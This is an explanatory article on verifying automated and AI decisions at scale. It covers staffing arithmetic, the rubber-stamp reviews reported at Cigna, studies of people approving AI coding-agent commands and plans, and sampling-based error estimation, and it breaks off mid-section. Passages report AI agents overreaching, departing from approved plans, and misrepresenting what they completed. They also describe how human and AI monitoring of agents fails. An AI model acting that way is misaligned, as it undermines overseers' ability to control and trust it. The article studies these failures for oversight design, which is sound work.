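# How billions of AI decisions can be checked without a person reviewing each one

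## How many decisions there are, and how many people can check

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and that takes effect unless something stops it. Online platforms remove posts this way, health insurers settle claims, and cloud companies grant or refuse access to data. Many of these choices are now AI decisions, made by a machine-learned model, which is a program whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The traditional safeguard is a person who looks at the decision and can overturn it, but in several industries software has long made decisions faster than people can review them. Finding out whether decisions are right when they far outnumber the people who could check them is a problem in law, statistics, computer security and AI safety research.

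### The terms, with one example

An example of an AI decision is a model reading an online marketplace listing for a used child's car seat, classifying the seat as a recalled product and taking the listing down. The marketplace might instead give the whole job to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending requests. The agent would take down the listing, refund the buyer's deposit and write to the seller.

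Verification means establishing whether a decision meets a stated standard. The standard can be loose ("no unsafe products") or exact. A specification states exactly what counts as a correct decision, for example "take a listing down if, and only if, its model number appears on the current recall list." A reviewer is a person who checks decisions, and a checker is software that checks them, whether or not it is AI. Escalation is when a checker passes a case to a person. An embedded check is part of the process that makes or carries out a decision, and the decision can't take effect without passing it. Here it could be a small program that looks up the seat's model number and blocks the takedown if the number is not on the list.

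The other terms are rates. Suppose the marketplace takes down a million listings a month, 20,000 of them wrongly. The base rate, the share of all decisions that are bad before any check, is 2%. A checker examines a random half of the takedowns, so its coverage, the share of decisions checked, is 50%. About 10,000 of the takedowns in that half are wrong. The checker flags 9,000 of them and misses 1,000, so its miss rate (or false-negative rate) is 10%. It also wrongly flags 4,900 of the 490,000 correct takedowns, so its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is 1%.

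The checker wrongly flags only one in a hundred correct takedowns, but correct takedowns are so much more common than wrong ones that more than a third of its flags are false alarms. Of the 20,000 wrong takedowns, 11,000 still stand, because 10,000 were never examined and the checker missed the other 1,000.

Real figures show the same effect of a low base rate. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the scores that large platforms gave their own moderation software for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy (the share of all items judged correctly) of 1.0000 and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items caught) of 0.52. Both figures can be correct if rule-breaking items are so rare that the software can miss almost half of them and still judge nearly every item correctly.

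### The staffing formula

A single line of arithmetic gives the number of people a checking scheme needs:

people needed = decisions × share checked × time per check ÷ working hours per person

A full-time year here means 2,000 hours, or forty hours a week for fifty weeks. The formula leaves out time for training, breaks and second opinions, so it underestimates the number of reviewers needed.

*GaleStorm™*, a proposal by Young, Teske and Thornton for AI systems that audit other AI systems, puts the number of US health insurance claims at 14 billion a year, or roughly 450 a second. Reviewing one percent of them, or 140 million claims, at two minutes each would take about 4.67 million hours. That would require about 2,300 people working 2,000 hours a year.

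Young and colleagues get "over 12,000 full-time auditors" from the same inputs, which give about 2,300. Their number would require checks that last a little over ten minutes each, or that cover about 5% of claims. They use it to argue that people cannot audit at this scale, so "the only viable solution is AI auditing AI." But a health system that spends $4 trillion a year (their figure) could pay 2,300 auditors, and probably 12,000. This doesn't settle whether checking 1% of claims would achieve much.

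The number of claims is also uncertain. The paper's only source for the 14 billion is a government fact sheet on health spending. The Week's *When the insurer says ‘no’* gives a much lower figure of about 5 billion claims a year, of which insurers deny about 850 million. Checking 1% of those 5 billion claims, at two minutes each, would take about 830 people. But denials are the decisions that hurt patients, and checking every denial at the same speed would take about 14,000 people. At ten minutes each, which is still quick for a medical file, it would take about 71,000.

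AI models also don't decide every claim. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 states were using AI for some operational purpose. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, AI systems help make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement." An insurer that uses AI somewhere does not necessarily use it on every claim, so the 14 billion figure is an upper limit on the number of AI decisions.

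The European Union keeps an official count of content moderation decisions. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons whenever they restrict something a user has posted. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, from 367 active platforms. Spending one minute on each would take 63.4 million hours. A full-time reviewer works about 1,000 hours in half a year, so checking them all in that time would need about 63,000 reviewers.

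Platforms employ far fewer. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. In that half-year TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. By the formula, spending a minute on each removal would take about 1,700 people, fewer than half of those moderators. But that would leave them much less time for everything else, including checking posts that the software left up. Leaving a post up is also an automated decision, but nobody files a statement of reasons for it.

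A few marketplaces dominate the 3.8 billion statements. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products in a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that aggregates the database by month. The eight large social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed only 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Spending a minute on each of those would take about 10,500 people, and YouTube alone reported 6,024 moderators. Some platforms also file far fewer statements than the number of actions they take. YouTube's own report listed about 30 million actions it took against user content on its own initiative, while the database held 0.17 million.

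The Commission's page lists 43% of decisions as fully automated, which is probably too low. Facebook and Instagram labeled none of their decisions fully automated in late 2025, although their reports described extensive automation. X labeled nearly all of its decisions manual but dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

Cloud computing involves far too many decisions for people to review each one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs an authorization engine that decides whether a requester may perform a given action on a given resource. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) puts its load at about one billion authorizations a second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the engine makes about 31.5 quadrillion decisions a year. Reviewing each one for a second would take 8.76 trillion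 hours, or about 4.4 billion full-time staff, which is more than half of the people alive.

This engine is ordinary software, not AI, and Amazon's engineers wrote it in a general-purpose programming language. Kristen Haught, who leads an identity security team at AWS, described its work as "a series of string matching" in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The engine finds the customer's rules that match the request, and permits the request if at least one of them allows it and none forbids it. The requester can be a person or an application, and AWS states that every request to its services goes through the engine. The engine therefore also allows or refuses requests from an AI agent working on a company's AWS servers.

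The number of decisions also grows faster than anyone could hire reviewers. AWS says the permission check handled a couple of thousand requests a second in 2011. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) reports around 400 million a second in 2021 and 1.2 billion in June 2025. By the end of 2025, Haught put the rate at 2 billion. At that rate, reviewing each decision for one second would take more staff than there are people.

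### From costly to impossible

The same formula, with the same assumptions for all three cases, gives these staff numbers:

| Decisions | 1% checked, two minutes each | 1% checked, ten minutes each | All checked, one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US insurance claims, 14 billion a year | 2,300 | 11,700 | 117,000 |
| Moderation decisions reported to the EU, 3.8 billion in 180 days | 1,300 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
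| AWS authorizations, 1 billion a second | 5.3 billion | 26 billion | 263 billion |

For claims and moderation, it is possible to hire enough people to do the checking, and the question is whether the errors they would catch are worth the wages. The time per check matters as much as the volume, since a careful ten-minute review costs five times as much as a two-minute glance. For cloud authorization, no budget would be enough to hire the people needed. Spending one minute on one request in a million would still take about 263,000 people, and the number falls to about 263 only if they check one in a billion.

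Uneven workloads, language differences and delays also limit human review. The formula spreads the work evenly over the year, but decisions arrive in bursts. Trujillo and colleagues found a two-day spike in YouTube's filings in mid-November 2025 with no matching rise in the delay between decision and filing, which suggests that the decisions also spiked. A staff sized for the average day would have fallen behind. The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable, but the EU has 24 official languages, and a reviewer who reads only Portuguese cannot judge a post in Finnish. Finally, an AWS service cannot act on a request until it receives the engine's decision, so even a one-second human check would hold up every program that depends on that service.

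### Three goals that "checking" can mean

How many decisions someone has to check depends on why they are checking, and people who argue about the number often have different goals in mind.

One goal is to know the overall error rate. A manager at the marketplace wants to know what share of takedowns are wrong, say about 2%, and whether last month was worse. A modest random sample is enough to estimate this, and it hardly needs to grow with the number of decisions. Even one in a billion AWS requests comes to more than 31 million cases a year.

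Another goal is to stop each bad decision. This demands far more, because every decision has to be checked before it takes effect. Even an exact error rate is not enough, because it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its moderation software in the second half of 2025, meaning that 97.6% of the items it flagged did break the rules. Trujillo and colleagues counted 169 million TikTok decisions in the database for those months, 91% of them fully automated. If the reported precision held for all of the automated decisions, about 3.7 million were wrong.

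Redress means that each person harmed by a bad decision gets it reversed or gets some compensation. It can come after the decision has taken effect, and nobody has to review the decisions that were right. But the person has to know about the decision and have somewhere to complain. For the seller of the car seat, a restored listing a week later may be good enough. A patient who wins back coverage after three months also has redress, but may have gone without the treatment. Some bad decisions give nobody a reason to complain, such as paying a fraudulent insurance claim or leaving a dangerous seat on sale.

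The available ways of checking serve these goals unequally:

- Reviewers can look at decisions one by one, which is only as good as the attention they give each case.
- A random sample yields the error rate of a whole stream of decisions from a small number of cases.
- Complaints and appeals leave it to the people affected to pick out the cases for review.
- AI checkers can examine every decision at machine speed, and they make mistakes of their own.
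- Escalation rules decide which cases go to a person, so that scarce hours go where a second look is most likely to change the outcome.
- Rules that software enforces before a decision takes effect can block every violation that someone has managed to specify exactly.
- Proofs and tamper-evident records let a machine confirm how a decision came about without taking the operator's word for it.

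## What happens when people review decisions one by one

The quality of each check tends to fall as the number of checks rises, but the staffing formula weights every hour of review equally. Employers cut the time per case, reviewers get used to approving, and people who mostly monitor software can lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

### Less time for each case

At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors came to spend almost no time on each case. Laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which uses a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. Software picks out claims that don't match the list, and a doctor signs the denials. According to former employees, PxDx automates decisions without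 AI, simply by comparing claims with the list.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total, according to internal company documents. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time doctors over those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

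One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, lost his first appeal and won only when an outside doctor read his records, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them, but did not explain why.

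Cigna had a financial reason to want such short reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Signing denials in batches made them cheap. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors. The reviews were short because Cigna had designed the process to let doctors sign without judging each case, not because the reviewers were tired.

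Courts have not settled whether that was lawful. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that on March 30, 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

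Two plaintiffs remained when both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on August 24, 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. A Cigna spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that this "copycat suit is baseless."

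Cigna doctors who did open the files also worked under time pressure. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said she kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired.

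Her account is only one person's, but research on patent examiners is consistent with it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of promotions that reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Attention over a long session

AI coding agents usually ask before running a command, which gives developers a chance to review it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people do this review. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode replaces most of the questions to the user with an AI checker that examines each action.

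A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a workspace set up for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt (a message asking whether the agent may run a command) showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

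The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the AI checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and missed only 6 that the testers had blocked. Requiring approval from both a person and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker stopped alone, and let the other 110 through.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been faster clickers from the start. But the drop fits earlier research, summarized in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), showing that people pay less attention to a security warning the more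 often they see it. Habituation explains only part of people's low blocking rate, because even early in a session they let about five in six dangerous commands through.

The 13.6% may not be a good estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no stake in the code, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic makes both the agent and the checker, and it published the result to support making auto mode the default. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the testers or the checker would have blocked harmless ones.

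Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were doing their own work, which removes one weakness of the experiment. But they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

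### Approving commands and approving plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. People may review better when they judge larger decisions. A plan describes the whole job, so a person can compare it with what they wanted, while a command is one of dozens or hundreds in a day and often interrupts something else. If the size of the decision explains the difference, an organization with limited review hours should use them on fewer, larger decisions.

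But both figures could have other explanations. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be nearly right. The evidence that people miss dangerous commands comes from the experiment, not the approval rate. Users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans people approved.

Prompts can also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. The prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. The paper lists uninformative approval as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyzed. If this is the main problem, a clearer prompt might help as much as a larger unit of review.

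Approving a plan also leaves a gap, because the agent can depart from it later and someone who reads only the plan won't notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. To test fairly whether people catch more flaws in plans or in single commands, researchers could hide the same flaw in a plan for some people and in a single command for others, then compare how many in each group caught it.

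### Confidence without accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are more prone to it when they see the machine's answer before forming their own. They can also misjudge how well they have checked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant's help wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

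An obvious response is to show reviewers more clearly what the machine did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and checked its work with the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that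 the agent was not using the official website.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study was exploratory, and each type of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

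For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record in a new interface and ran a controlled comparison with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

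Their confidence rose anyway, from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when they had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82. Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the result is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence of a good review.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. People readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, against which they were the only remaining safeguard, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

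### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer," and argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

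Some users describe this happening to them. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said that after seeing the system do well, "then I become mindless." Another said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Checking less after a run of good results can be a sensible use of time, and several people said they did it deliberately for unimportant tasks. But they may not notice when an important task needs more attention.

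The evidence that supervising agents causes lasting skill loss is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on agents is self-reported, and the brain activity study they mention looked at people writing essays, not checking decisions. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. There is some sign of adaptation, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which may mean they have learned when to pay attention.

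### When review becomes nominal

Naito sets out an argument about what happens when reviewers don't have enough time. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the time each one needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

The staffing formula can also be rearranged to start from the staff an organization has. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some items or look at each less thoroughly, and the chance of catching an error, d, falls. If p is the share of items that are wrong, reviewers catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). The organization sees only the errors they catch, so if d falls quickly enough, its records show fewer errors and the process appears to be improving. Review has then become nominal, because people still sign off on cases that they may not have examined.

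Hiring may only delay the point when the load exceeds review capacity, because the load can grow by a percentage each year while staff grows by a fixed number. Suppose an office has twice the review hours it needs and its load grows by 30% a year. With constant staff, the load exceeds capacity after 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original staff every year extends that to 3.9 years. Cutting the load's growth to 15% without hiring extends it to about five years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review.

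The argument holds only where a person or organization is accountable for errors, no mechanical test can establish whether an item is correct, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and academic journals meet these conditions. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital where a fixed staff checks AI-assisted diagnoses doesn't meet the conditions, because its caseload can't grow in the same way. An organization whose capacity grows by at least the same percentage as its load would also avoid the problem. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

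Some people would accept nominal review if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Naito replies that the total number of errors matters where errors can do severe harm. With the number of decisions growing by 30% a year, the error rate would have to fall by about 23% a year to keep the number of errors constant.

If anything, the inequality overstates how well human review works. Reviewers need enough hours, but they can have enough and still review poorly. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Review can also become nominal without a surge in volume, as it did at Cigna, which could have hired more doctors but found it cheaper not to.

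### Attempts to improve the review

Mitchell and colleagues think that organizations can prevent much of this decline by designing the reviewer's job differently. Some of their proposals add steps that make the reviewer think before agreeing. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question about the assumption behind the approval. Other proposals reduce the number of approvals. The agent can act freely within set limits, software checks whatever needs no judgment, and the reviewer sees related changes in a finished batch.

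Employers would also enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and regularly have them do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers should not benefit from approving a decision or have an output target. Such a rule would have removed the pressure Day described at Cigna.

They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Planting errors measures detection directly, unlike approval rates and confidence scores. It also makes errors less rare, and Naito cites research showing that people disproportionately miss rare errors. But this monitoring can become workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

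Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on earlier research and have not tested them together. Several would require more staff, because friction lengthens each check and breaks take people away from the work. Automatic checks and limits on what needs approval reduce the load instead. Users may also resist. The paper cites early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

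The trials described here give little evidence so far that redesigning review helps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a way of giving people fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

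One group approved or rejected every action, and a second had an AI model do the reviewing. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each category. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreach back to them for a decision. They then approved much of it, so having fewer prompts did not make them more careful. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

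One-by-one review looks better in the same trial than in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's figures imply that the people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, roughly as much as the AI reviewer. They had only 18 prompts to answer, each describing the action, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A developer, by contrast, may approve a hundred harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but people may well do better when cases are few, descriptions are clear and errors are not too rare.

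*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one-by-one approval selectively, because it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput." A person would approve decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people, while the organization monitors the rest and reviews overall results. Anthropic similarly recommends that its users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on, even with auto mode on.

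## Checking a random sample

An organization that cannot review every decision can estimate how often its decisions are wrong by having people carefully review a random sample. The share of errors they find in the sample is the estimate for all decisions. The amount of review needed depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be.

### How large the sample has to be

Two random samples from the same decisions will rarely contain exactly the same share of errors, so any estimate has a margin of error. By convention, statisticians usually choose a margin with 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 samples would give an estimate within that margin of the true rate. The number of cases this takes is about

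n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the true error rate, m is the margin and 1.96 is the constant for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, but p × (1 − p) is never larger than 0.25, its value when half of all decisions are wrong. With that worst case and a margin of one percentage point (m = 0.01), n comes to 9,604.

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, because a randomly drawn case is equally informative about the error rate whether it comes from a million decisions or a trillion. Reviewers can check slightly fewer cases when the sample is a larger share of the total. They need 9,513 cases for a million decisions and the full 9,604 for a trillion.

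Checking 1% of US insurance claims would take about 2,300 people, but estimating the error rate requires far fewer checks. One person could review a random sample of 9,604 claims in eight weeks at two minutes each. Five people could spend an hour on each claim and finish within a year.

Longer reviews are a good use of the savings, because the formula assumes that reviewers are always right. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of reviewers' mistakes. If 2% of takedowns are wrong and reviewers catch only 60% of those errors, their estimate will settle near 1.2%, no matter how many cases they read.

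Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A one-point margin is wide when the error rate is about 2%, and narrowing it to a tenth of a point would take about 75,000 cases. Each separate rate also needs its own sample, so a platform that wanted a one-point margin for each of the EU's 24 official languages might need about 230,000 cases in total.

### Medicare's yearly payment audit

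Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, estimates its payment errors every year by checking a random sample of payments. The audit covers fee-for-service Medicare, in which the government pays for each service a patient receives. As with AI decisions, there are too many payments to review each one.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the audit, called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing. According to the agency's manual, CMS (2026), the program checks whether Medicare properly paid or denied the claims in a stratified random sample. In a stratified sample, auditors divide the claims into groups and draw at random from each group.

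Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports the agency's estimate that it paid out $28.83 billion improperly in the 2025 fiscal year, or 6.55% of the money. The estimate for the year before was $31.7 billion, or 7.66%. Dividing the 2025 amount by its rate shows that the sample represented about $440 billion in payments. Because the rate is a share of dollars, an error in an expensive hospital claim counts for more than one in a claim for a blood test. The margin of error therefore depends on how much the dollar errors vary from claim to claim, instead of on p × (1 − p).

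The agency stresses that the rate does not measure fraud. It includes underpayments and payments with too little documentation, so some of the "improper" money may have gone to the right provider for the right service. An error rate depends on the standard that reviewers apply.

The audit also gives rates for particular groups. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026), written for a nursing home trade association, reports that skilled nursing facilities had an improper payment rate of 11.8%, or $4.3 billion, down from 17.2% a year earlier. By these figures, the facilities received about 8% of the money but accounted for about 15% of the improper payments, which is a reason to check their claims more closely.

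The agency compares the overall result with a 10% compliance threshold, which it says it has met for nine years. The result doesn't show which claims outside the sample were wrong. MedPAC (2026), a body that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the other contractors Medicare hires to find those claims. Program-integrity contractors investigate suspicious claims and refer cases to law enforcement. Recovery auditors do targeted audits, and another contractor reviews medical records. Medicare uses the random sample to measure errors and the targeted investigations to recover money.

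An audit of claims can also miss decisions that never lead to a claim. In 2026 Medicare began testing AI in prior authorization (approval before treatment) for selected services. MedPAC notes that the participating companies are rewarded for reducing unnecessary spending. If a company wrongly refuses a treatment and the patient gives up on it, the auditors may have no claim to sample. Measuring those errors would take a separate sample of the refusals.

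### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample, they can still put an upper limit on the error rate, though the rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n clean cases, the organization can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, for example, the limit is about 1%.

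Showing that errors occur less than once in a million decisions takes 3 million checks with no errors found. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. Finding one error would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 in a million, and reviewers would need to check about 1.7 million more decisions without finding another error to bring it below one in a million.

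Even a rate that low can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query AI models billions of times a day, rare worst-case behavior will occur. At a billion queries a day, one failure per million queries means a thousand failures a day.

AI graders make larger samples practical. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. One of the five models then graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behavior. By the rule of three, a behavior with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a model's replies. A person spending two minutes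 on each reply would have needed about 1.7 years of full-time work for each model.

When a behavior is very rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases. If the behavior occurs in 0.003% of replies, a sample of 100,000 would contain about three real cases. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms in the same sample.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared their results with the rates in real ChatGPT use, to see whether WildChat's old public chats could stand in for current private ones. Ninety-five percent of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is useful for telling common failures from rare ones, but the error is much larger than the sampling formula would suggest. For six behaviors related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model had completed, the errors were about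 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains little of this kind of work. The margin of error covers only chance variation in which decisions are sampled, and it assumes that the sample comes from the decisions the organization wants to know about.

### Errors outside the sample

Suppose a system makes a billion decisions and ten of them are disastrous. A 1% sample contains 10 million cases, which would take about 167 person-years to review at two minutes each. Each disaster has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The reviewers therefore have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

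To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, they would have to examine about 26% of all the decisions, which would take about 4,300 person-years. Even then, they could expect to find only two or three.

A sample also does not directly help the people outside it. If the marketplace reviews 9,604 of its million takedowns, it will find about 190 of the 20,000 wrong ones. It can restore those listings, but about 19,800 others stay down. The sample can help those sellers indirectly if the errors have a common cause. If most of the 190 came from an outdated recall list, the marketplace could find every takedown that relied on the list and reverse the wrong ones, though the sellers would already have lost sales by then.

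Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, warns against "confusing a sample of decisions with a system for governing decisions." In its hypothetical example, an insurer goes from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after introducing AI, while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. The article treats this as a loss of oversight, which is true if the reviews are meant to catch bad decisions. At an error rate of 2%, unreviewed errors would rise from 18 to 95 a week.

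But the insurer would know its error rate more precisely, because it would be reviewing 250 cases a week instead of 100. The percentage reviewed is a poor measure of an audit for either purpose without the total number of decisions. The article more usefully suggests setting the amount of review by the harm an error could do, and increasing it when something changes, such as a new model, new data or a jump in complaints. Regular samples can also show whether an automatic checker is getting worse.

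### Sampling risky groups more heavily

With a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on decisions that were right. If the organization knows where errors are more common, it can draw more cases from there and still estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose 50,000 of the marketplace's million takedowns affect new sellers, and 20% of those are wrong. About 1.05% of the other 950,000 are wrong, so each group contains about 10,000 errors. A simple random sample of 2,000 takedowns would contain about 40 errors, while a sample of 1,000 from each group would contain about 210.

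The raw error rate in that second sample is 10.5%, more than five times the true rate. To correct for this, the marketplace weights each group's rate by the group's share of all takedowns:

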